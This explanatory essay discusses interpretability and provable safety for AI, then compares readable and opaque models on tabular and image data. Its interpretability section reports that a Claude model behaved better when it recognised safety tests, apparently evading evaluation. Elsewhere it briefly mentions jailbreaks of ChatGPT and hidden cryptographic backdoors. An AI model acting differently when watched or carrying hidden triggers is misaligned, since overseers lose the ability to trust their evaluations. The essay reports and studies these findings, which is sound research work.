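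She used to think that low-stakes uses such as advertising didn't justify the extra effort of training a readable model, but ChatGPT changed her mind. She argues that if people can't interpret large language models, the models will be harder to control and will probably help misinformation spread. But she can't point to a readable counterpart to ChatGPT, only to people working on readable models of language. Her case is much stronger for bail and biopsies, where readable models exist, than for chatbots.

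### Systems that come with proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, apply the idea of restricted construction to the most powerful systems. They want people to run only software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, such as never giving access to a computer without valid credentials. They would still use AI, including neural networks, to discover algorithms and knowledge. AI would then rewrite these discoveries as ordinary code and supply the proof. Chips would check the proof and block any code without one.

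The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI might write a proof too long for anyone to read, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a program that checks it needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People have to trust the checker and the specification but not the AI, since no amount of intelligence lets it prove something false. Tegmark and Omohundro make the prediction, which they call controversial, that the software that eventually runs will generally not be a neural network, because they consider the insides of language models too messy to verify.

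Programmers already verify some software this way. In the language Dafny, they state what a program should do, and a tool tries to prove that it does, sometimes with hints such as a value that counts down to show that a loop will end. Engineers have also built an operating-system core, seL4, with proofs of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan effort", but they expected AI to make such work routine. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a standard library, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. The trend is encouraging, but those theorems were already stated precisely and had known proofs, whereas a developer would need new proofs about new and much larger programs.

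Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

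For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, the car's own parts and other road users. The specification would include rules about collisions and a smaller set of rules for a backup system that takes over when conditions fall outside the model. The car could still use neural networks to see and plan, because the guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the AI at the core. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore let the network remain opaque and put readable parts around it, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly replace it with readable code.

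They reject testing as a substitute, however thorough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also use cryptography to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is very hard to find. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong enough. The lowest of these three requires a formula for how many cases the tests have left uncovered, and improvised tests by staff or attackers can't provide one.

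Neither proposal has become normal practice by 2026, and the most widely used AI systems still come without such guarantees.

### The proof depends on a model of the world

Critics object that a proof about a real-world system is only as good as its assumptions about the world. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, since a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. More ordinary oversights would undermine a proof just as much. The essay *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* considers a light bulb controller with fully verified software. If the switch it operates starts a fire, or a saboteur heats the processor with a hair dryer until it makes errors, the theorems no longer apply.

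Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system with a valid proof will stay within its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for a million steps would require an ε of about one in a hundred million. But using the formula requires knowing ε, and critics worry precisely about unknown errors in the model.

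Their next reply is that the most worrying AI systems would be ones that carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could do only if accurate models of the world were possible. This doesn't show that people could check such a model, because it might exist only in the dangerous system's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with human behaviour. They doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. A car could meet that standard by allowing for any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, but it would have to drive past people very slowly. Using a readable but less accurate model therefore reduces performance, a loss that advocates of refusal said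 they were willing to accept.

Finally, they reply that the objection applies to every safety strategy. People who rely on tests also make assumptions about the world, such as that the system will meet conditions like those in the tests, and a world model merely makes the assumptions explicit. This is a good answer to someone who prefers testing, but a weaker one to someone who would rather not build the system, because that person doesn't need an accurate model of what it would do.

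The specification raises a similar problem, because "never give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical definition. If developers substitute something measurable, a capable system may satisfy the measure while causing harm. Both groups of researchers therefore point to easier targets, including DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* goes further and suggests redesigning parts of the world so that automated reasoning works well there. The hard questions about AI would then arise only where those parts meet everything else.

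### What people refuse when they refuse opacity

These proposals ask people to give up different things. Refusing opacity can mean using a weaker method for the same job, as when a bank lends by a short list of rules. The bank accepts more bad predictions so that it can check each one. The expected-value table describes this choice, which exists only where a readable method works at all. For general intelligence, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* describes such alternatives as probably "fake options".

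Refusing opacity can also mean confining opaque systems to some uses. Rudin originally drew the boundary according to the stakes, accepting opaque systems in advertising but not in medicine. Tegmark and Omohundro draw it by stage of work, allowing neural networks to discover an algorithm but generally not to be the system that runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that communicates only with a theorem prover and learns nothing about the outside world beyond mathematics and computer science. Confinement keeps much of the benefit of opaque systems, but someone has to choose the right boundary and enforce it. Rudin's change of mind about chatbots shows how easily a use that looks harmless can be wrongly allowed.

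Finally, people can refuse to build the system at all. The LessWrong commenter who called inscrutability inevitable favoured this. The commenter thought readable systems were unworkable and opaque ones unsafe, which left only a permanent worldwide halt, almost certainly within five to ten years, or building something more powerful than people and hoping it would like to keep them as pets.

A person can call opacity inevitable and still favour a halt, just as someone who thinks every coal fire produces smoke can decide not to light one. In terms of the table, the commenter removed the column for the readable system and set the chance of disaster high enough that building neither system was better than building the opaque one.

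## The case that any sufficiently capable system would be hard to read

Some people expect that a symbolic system with the abilities of a large language model would be about as hard to read as the model itself. If they are right, a developer who gave up neural networks for readability would lose performance and get little in return, at least at the highest levels of ability.

### What the labels do

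John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a small causal model of the kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each arrow means that one thing influences another:

```
season --> sprinkler --> wet pavement --> slippery pavement
season --> rain -------> wet pavement
```

A program can use this model to work out, for example, how likely it is to have rained, given that the pavement is wet. The model looks very easy to read. But the program's calculations never depend on the English words, and it would produce the same numbers if someone replaced them with random strings:

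```
k7 --> q2 --> m9 --> x4
k7 --> b5 --> m9
```

This version could equally describe someone's sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and how much the person exercises. Both affect how well the person sleeps, which affects how much work they get done the next day.

Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean working out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world, as researchers do when they find a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees. Somebody also has to check that a node labelled "tree" in a causal model tracks trees, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at this than at interpreting the network's unit. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their unlabelled units make it obvious that nobody knows what they mean, whereas people who see a label like "sprinkler" can wrongly think they know what the node means.

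His argument works best for quantities deep inside a large model, far from anything a person can observe. It works less well when the code connects a label to the world. Graham's spam filter searched each message for the word "click", so replacing that label with a random string would have broken the filter. Labels can also help people even when they are inaccurate. Con Edison's engineers could object to the neutral cables in Rudin's model because the variable had a name they recognised, which they could not have done if it had been called "k7".

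### Five parameters or a trillion

One reader agreed with most of Wentworth's post but thought its title went too far. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable, and recommending the smaller one for its clarity would be misleading.

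A person who inspected one parameter per second without a break would finish 5 parameters in five seconds and 5,000 in under an hour and a half. A trillion would take about 32,000 years, and a quadrillion about 32 million. The larger model takes a thousand times longer in both comparisons, but the difference changes what a person can do only in the smaller pair, because no one could finish inspecting either model in the larger pair.

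The reader wanted the post to distinguish today's probabilistic models, which usually have a handful of meaningful parameters, from versions scaled up to general intelligence. The reader expected those to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data.

Between these extremes, a thousandfold saving could matter a great deal, because it would turn a billion weights into a million statements, and teams of programmers maintain programs with a million lines. So the strength of Wentworth's conclusion depends on how many statements a task requires. Predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan may require only a few, but there are reasons to think that holding a conversation on any subject requires far more.

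### Where the facts about tyres go

Byrnes gives one reason to expect any sufficiently capable system to be hard to read. Programmers must either write down facts such as "tires are usually black" or leave a program to learn them. Either way, the complexity ends up in the system, whether it uses rules or matrices.

Tyres are one of the easier cases. A system that can converse about anything also needs the knowledge that some people consider it gauche to wear white after Labor Day, and that a certain inequality is worth trying on a certain kind of mathematical problem. Such knowledge is hard to state precisely, and there is an enormous amount of it.

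One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested how programmers might avoid writing down every fact. A program with a readable model of chemistry and a readable method for moving between levels of description could work out the colour of a tyre from what it is made of. But programmers would still have to specify what manufacturers put in tyres, which is the kind of fact they were trying to leave out. And in practice, nobody could derive the rule about Labor Day from chemistry.

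In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn reaches a similar conclusion from what models learn. A network trained on images builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Language covers far more than images do, because people can write about things that exist, might exist or could not exist. Any model that predicts all human writing well, whatever its form, therefore has to represent a great deal of the world. 1a3orn is highly confident that any machine learning model that matches transformers (the network design behind current language models) at predicting text will be very hard to interpret at first.

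This prediction is about models that learn. Byrnes's dilemma extends it to programs that people write by hand, since a program with the same knowledge has to contain that knowledge somewhere. But nobody has been able to test the prediction, because no other kind of system yet predicts text as well as a transformer.

1a3orn also offers indirect evidence that general intelligence needs a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals seem to have become intelligent by adding neurons, and flying species, which could not carry heavy skulls, evolved smaller neurons so that more would fit. This is suggestive, but evolution could only build on cells and could hardly have produced a database of written rules.

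If intelligence does need such units, matrices may be the most readable version of them. A digital network computes in regular steps, and anyone who has the file can copy every weight exactly. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and the strength of even one connection between them is hard to measure. A developer who rejected matrices could therefore end up with a system that is harder to read.

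### Legg's theorem

People who expect capable systems to be complicated often cite a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Solomonoff induction, an elegant theory of prediction, covers every sequence that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out. Legg asked whether a short program that a computer can run could learn to predict a very wide range of sequences.

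He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Mathematicians call this length the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, or K. A million alternating ones and zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole list. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

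A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He then proves that complexity is unavoidable:

```
If p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c
```

The constant c doesn't depend on n or the predictor. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. If n is a million bits, the excess is about 40 bits plus a constant. So the simplest program that can learn everything up to a given complexity is itself about that complex.

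The proof uses a sequence designed to defeat the predictor. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses when it is run on the bits before it. For example, if a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence 101010… makes it wrong at every step. A predictor that guesses 0 for the first two bits and then repeats the bit from two places back does well on 101010… but gets every bit of 11001100… wrong.

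A program that generates the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor p and a short instruction to flip each guess, so its length is at most K(p) plus a constant. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, so p itself can't be much simpler than n.

Cole Wyeth applies this result to language models in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. People care less about how well a transformer predicts during training than about the finished model, which can pick up new patterns from its prompt. By that stage a highly complicated object is doing the learning, which fits Legg's theorem. Wyeth expects such a system to end up looking like noise, partly because of compression. Any pattern found in a perfectly compressed object could be used to compress it further, and understanding may itself be a form of compression.

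### How far the theorem reaches

Legg's theorem applies to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right every time once the tosses end. If the parts of the world that matter to people have convenient patterns, a fairly simple system might be able to learn them.

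Legg also proves that the sequences that require complex predictors take an extremely large number of steps to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate, at least from some point on. It runs all programs of up to n bits for a limited time and predicts the next bit using one that has matched the sequence so far. Legg describes the sequences this predictor cannot learn as practically impossible to compute, so it is doubtful that they include anything people write or observe.

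This short predictor is useless in practice because it may need about 6 × 10^60 steps after reading just 100 bits. A real system has to answer quickly and learn from limited data, so it has to store a great deal that it has no time to work out. This seems to explain why capable systems are large better than the theorem does, but Legg didn't prove it, and it doesn't show how large they have to be.

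Legg also shows that, in any consistent formal system that can express the claim, nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n once n passes some limit. He estimates this limit at around 1,000, and concludes that research on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the result doesn't rule out proofs of properties narrower than extreme generality, such as the ones Tegmark and Omohundro want.

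### Long descriptions can be well organised

Kolmogorov complexity measures only length. No short program could generate Wikipedia, and nobody could keep all of it in mind, but people find it easy to use because they can go straight to the article they need. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of Legg's theorem used this example to argue that a complex system needn't be a "monolithic, irreducibly complex mess", and thought that the world itself could be divided into small parts that people could understand separately.

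Some large programs already have this kind of structure. The Unity game engine contains a model of the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan contains a model of how light forms images, and GLEAMviz contains a model of how epidemics spread through populations. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of any of these programs, but a programmer who wants to change how RenderMan draws shadows can look for the relevant code.

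Good organisation reduces the number of interactions a reader has to consider. If a system has 1,000 parts and any two of them can affect each other, there are 499,500 pairs to check. If each part interacts with only ten others, there are 5,000, about a hundredth as many.

These examples show that a long program can be readable, but they don't show how to get one that contains as much knowledge as a language model. People understood optics before they wrote RenderMan, and they divided the code along lines they already knew. There is little reason to expect a learning algorithm to organise knowledge that way. Researchers have tried to make it happen by training networks to be readable from the start or having them write readable programs. A sceptic in a related discussion accepted that such methods can produce a readable model of handwritten characters, but feared that the readability would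 disappear in a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated.

Encyclopedias are also easier to read than systems that act. Each article makes sense on its own, whereas a decision may depend on thousands of items at once. A person might look up every item and still not follow how the system combined them, just as people could read Deep Blue's rules but not follow its search. Legg's theorem and Byrnes's dilemma are therefore good reasons to expect a very capable system to be large, but much weaker reasons to expect that nobody could navigate it.

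### Opacity as present ignorance

1a3orn also argues that "inscrutable" describes how well people understand a network rather than the network itself. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's tables of observations to discover his laws of planetary motion, but an astronomer looking through the same tables in 1600 could have called the movements of the heavens inscrutable and wrongly recommended a completely different approach.

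Kepler succeeded because a few short laws account for a very long list of planetary positions. Much of that list had low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program could produce it. A network may well contain similar regularities, such as a general method for adding numbers. But no short law will yield the colour of tyres, the etiquette of Labor Day and everything else a language model has learned. If 1a3orn is right that the difficulty comes from the subject matter, research could reveal how a network does many things without ever making the whole network simple.

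Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in their success, makes the optimistic case in more detail. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that biologists have learned a great deal about living things from imperfect measurements, while researchers who study a neural network can see every weight and repeat any experiment. Researchers have also found orderly structure inside these networks. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a network trained on genomes. Others found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so there may be much left to discover. It also admitted that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will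 eventually be able to explain.

### What researchers could explain by 2025

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal features that led a model to a particular output on a particular prompt. They estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the examples they highlighted were successes. A quarter is impressive for a network whose developers didn't design it to be readable, but each graph covers a single prompt, and people can send a language model any prompt they like.

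In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable concepts. The rewritten activity doesn't quite match the original, and the team saw no sign that the error would go away. The team had also predicted that classifiers built from these concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

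The team gave several other reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Networks store concepts in overlapping patterns, sometimes spread across several layers. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did. Newer systems also work through long chains of steps and use outside tools, so researchers have a much more complicated process to explain.

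Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already expressed these doubts in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". In the excerpts quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic prospect of understanding one well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

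He and his colleagues still think that partial understanding can be very useful. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become better at telling tests from real use, and it behaved especially well in tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Their very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to show that the original result was misleading. They couldn't conclude that 8% was the true rate, though, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem.

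People drew different conclusions from DeepMind's change of course. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing sceptic said the outcome was entirely foreseeable. Another commenter worried that researchers were giving up on deep understanding too soon, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team didn't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment. The team's experience is good evidence about the methods researchers had tried by 2025, but a few years of work by a small field can't show that networks are unreadable in principle.

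### A partial reading of Claude in 2026

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that reads a model's internal activity as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in its numbers would alter the numbers in the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is:

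```
J      = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)
scores = W × J × h
```

Here h is the list of numbers at the layer in question, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final numbers into a score for each word or word fragment it can produce. The highest-scoring words and fragments are those that this layer's activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

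In one test the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. In another test they asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of its activity with one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". This shows that the activity they were reading influenced the answer and didn't merely accompany it.

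The readable part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activity, and a median of only 6–7% for the model's representation of a single concept. But it had a large effect on what the model reported. When researchers swapped the readable part of one concept's representation for that of another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

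These percentages don't mean that researchers can explain 10% of what Claude does, because a signal's size doesn't determine how much it matters. Experiments that suppressed the readable part give a better indication. According to Anthropic, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. The lens therefore shows researchers some of the most interesting processing, but most of what the model does happens elsewhere.

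Even in the layers where the lens works best, it produces only a list of words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connected them, and a concept without a single-word name may not show up clearly. Some readings made no sense to the researchers, who haven't systematically measured how often this happens. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for spotting harmful plans but don't claim it is sufficient. If training had reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, the model might carry it out without using the readable part.

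In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readings are mostly noise. The researchers don't know why. Those layers may handle low-level features of the text that the model never puts into words, or they may contain concepts in a form that the lens can't detect. A better lens would make these layers readable only in the second case.

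## How much performance a readable model gives up

How strongly competition favours opaque AI depends on how much performance a developer loses, or how much extra money or computation they need, when they use a readable model instead of the best opaque one. Estimates for several types of data range from no loss to a thousandfold increase in computation, partly because researchers define "readable" differently.

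### Rule lists and additive models

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their data in tables. Each row describes a person or an event, and each column holds a named variable, such as age or income, which a rule can refer to directly.

A rule list is a series of conditions in a fixed order, and the first condition that applies decides the case. An invented list for loans might look like this:

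```
if missed payments > 2               → refuse
else if debt > half of income        → refuse
else if account older than 5 years   → approve
else if income > 30,000              → approve
else                                 → refuse
```

Someone with one missed payment, few debts and a seven-year-old account gets the loan under the third rule. They can see which facts mattered and what would have led to a refusal. A decision tree is similar, except that the answer to each question determines which question comes next.

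A generalised additive model gives each variable its own score and adds up the scores. The function that turns a variable into a score is its shape function. According to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), additive models are more accurate than simple linear ones because a shape function can be as complicated as the data require, and people can still interpret them easily because the variables don't interact. An additive model of reoffending might be:

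```
score       = −0.6 + f(age) + g(previous convictions)
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

If f is 0.8 at age 22 and −0.5 at age 50, and g is 0.5 for three convictions, the model gives a 22-year-old with three convictions a 67% chance of reoffending and a 50-year-old with the same record a 35% chance. A linear model would have to change the score by the same amount for every year of age. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says she knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which that would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off. An additive model can follow that curve, and anyone can check the curve by plotting f.

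Three convictions add 0.5 to the score at any age, so if convictions are a stronger warning sign in young people, the model won't capture this unless someone adds a function of both age and convictions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to choose such combinations using large pretrained networks, so opaque models can help people build readable ones.

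Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are a widely used type of additive model that builds each shape function from small decision trees. The training algorithm cycles through the variables, each time adding a tree that uses only that variable to correct some of the remaining error. Boosted trees, the main alternative to EBMs, also add up many small trees, but each tree can combine several variables, so a person can read any one tree and still be unable to follow the total.

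### Why a simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, an algorithm he had helped create in 1984. CART picks questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best whole tree. Computers can now find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Cheaper computation has therefore improved readable models too, which complicates Sutton's lesson a little further.

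Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a measure:

```
Rashomon set   = every model f in class F with  loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + ε
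Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F
```

F is the class of models someone is considering, such as all decision trees with up to four levels of questions, and ε is the extra loss they will tolerate. If the best tree is wrong in 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class that is wrong in at most 31% of cases.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose the best formula for a loan's risk multiplies three variables by 1.93, −0.88 and 3.12. If every formula with weights within 0.2 of these works almost as well, so does the one with weights 2, −1 and 3, which a loan officer can calculate by hand. If only formulas with almost exactly the original weights work well, rounding them makes the predictions worse. Rudin says that simple scorecards can match opaque models in many applications if people optimise them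 properly.

This reasoning works only if each complicated model has a simple one close to it. That is plausible for a wavy curve, which usually has a smoother curve near it, but much less so for a network that recognises chairs, because no short list of rules about individual pixels does nearly the same thing.

Finding the best small model can take an impractical amount of computation, so it helps to know in advance whether the search is worthwhile. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods first. If the methods all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and may contain a readable model. The researchers also tried increasingly complex models on 52 public datasets. In every case, training error first fell and then levelled off as complexity increased, while the share of good models in the class shrank.

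### How noise narrows the gap

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* why tabular data about people so often have large Rashomon sets. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcome the model has to predict. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends within two years depends partly on whether they happen to find a job.

Suppose a complex model is wrong in 2% of cases and a simple one in 6%. Suppose also that chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, whatever the models predicted. The complex model is now wrong where it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or where it was right and the outcome was reversed. Its error rate is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 30.8%. The simple model's is 32.4%.

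| Outcomes reversed by chance | Complex model's error | Simple model's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| 30% | 30.8% | 32.4% | 1.6 points |

If ε is two percentage points, the simple model is in the Rashomon set only when the outcomes are noisy. In general, if chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, the gap in accuracy between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

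Noise also makes performance harder to measure. In a test on 500 people, chance typically moves a measured error rate of 2% by about 0.6 points, and one of 31% by about 2.1 points. A complex model can also fit the random outcomes in its training data, which makes it perform worse on new cases. Semenova and colleagues expect analysts to notice the worse performance and switch to a simpler class of models, where good models make up a larger share of the class. In tests on 19 datasets, using decision trees and linear models, they confirmed that this share is larger in simpler classes.

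They then reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the small decision trees that performed nearly as well as the best one. On average, the number rose as they reversed more outcomes. Noisier datasets, including COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and FICO (credit data), also had more such trees to begin with.

This is encouraging for courts and lenders, but the counts show only that many small trees do about as well as the best small tree. An opaque model could still beat them all. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported mostly by experiments rather than theory.

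The argument is weaker if the noise comes from poor record-keeping, which Semenova and colleagues also count as noise. If chance decides 30% of cases in the way described, the simple model is 1.6 points less accurate. But if clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the complex model would still predict 98% of the actual outcomes correctly, and the simple model 94%. The simple model would look almost as good in the test despite being four points worse.

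### Scores on tables

In at least one project, a readable model seems to have given up no performance. When Rudin worked on New York's manholes, complex methods such as boosting did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear method. She says that readability made the final result more accurate, because comments from Con Edison's engineers helped her team correct the data. She gives no figures, and these records were unusually messy. But the example shows that comparing models on a fixed dataset can overstate how much performance a readable model gives up, because it leaves out the mistakes that readers would have caught.

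Some broader comparisons also favour readable models. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Zschech and colleagues compared five additive models with six traditional methods and found no strict trade-off between interpretability and performance. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared a wider range of additive models with other methods, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

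Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train. The comparison included no opaque models, so it measures this extra training time but not how much accuracy a readable model gives up.

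The benchmark TabArena compares readable and opaque methods directly. It covers 51 datasets and ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, with a basic random forest (a large collection of decision trees) fixed at 1,000. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it in about 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The benchmark also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match that of the best method on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

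By 2026, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables had replaced boosted trees as the strongest competitors. TabPFN, for example, learned from artificial tables. A user gives it rows with known outcomes together with new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls TabPFN's processing opaque, in contrast with that of traditional models for tables.

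*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces TabArena's ratings for 99 methods. The last column below is estimated from the improvability figures, with the EBM's error set to 100. The estimates are rough because averages of percentages don't combine exactly.

| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% | 82 |
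| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6% | 85 |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,389 | 16.9% | 95 |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% | 100 |
| Linear, tuned | linear model | 949 | 34.6% | 120 |

Elo ratings imply that the EBM would beat CatBoost on a little over a quarter of the datasets and TabPFN-3.5 on about one in 40. But Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. CatBoost's error is only about 5% lower than the EBM's, and TabPFN-3.5's is about 15% lower. The earlier figures in *TabArena* (2025) put CatBoost's advantage at about 8%. The EBM improves on the linear model by more than CatBoost improves on the EBM, which supports Rudin's complaint that people who believe readability greatly reduces performance are often thinking of linear models.

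The readable model is also faster. In the 2025 figures, a tuned EBM took 0.02 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, compared with 0.08 for a tuned CatBoost model and over 21 for an ensemble built from an earlier TabPFN. A company that cares about running costs could therefore prefer the EBM even if it doesn't value readability.

These results count against Rudin's 2025 claim, at least in its broadest form, that complex neural networks had not made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". Pretrained networks now lead the table, and *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. Rudin could fairly answer that her claim concerned noisy data and that these averages mix noisy and clean datasets. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks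 overlook strengths specific to particular models. Settling this would require comparing EBMs with pretrained networks on only the noisiest datasets.

TabArena's ratings measure how well models predict, and the EBM counts as readable only because of its form. Billa and colleagues used the sparsity of linear models and the size of trees as proxies for readability, which they considered too subjective to compare across different kinds of model. Neither approach tests whether a loan officer or judge could find a mistake in the model. An additive model with 200 variables has 200 graphs, and few people would check them all.

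### Images

Rudin calls image recognition a non-noisy problem because a picture that contains a chair always contains one, so the argument from noise gives no reason to expect a simple model to do well. Short rules and separate shape functions are also of little use when the inputs are individual pixels. Researchers who want a readable image model usually start with a neural network and restrict how it reaches its answer.

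One such restriction is a concept bottleneck. To identify a bird, for example, the network has to score named traits such as "hooked beak" and "red breast", then choose the species from those scores alone. A birdwatcher can check the scores and correct a wrong one, but can't see how the network got them from the pixels. The effect on accuracy depends on the list of traits. If two species differ only in a trait that isn't on the list, the model can't tell them apart. Developers can add unlabelled traits to recover the lost accuracy, but then part of each decision is unreadable again.

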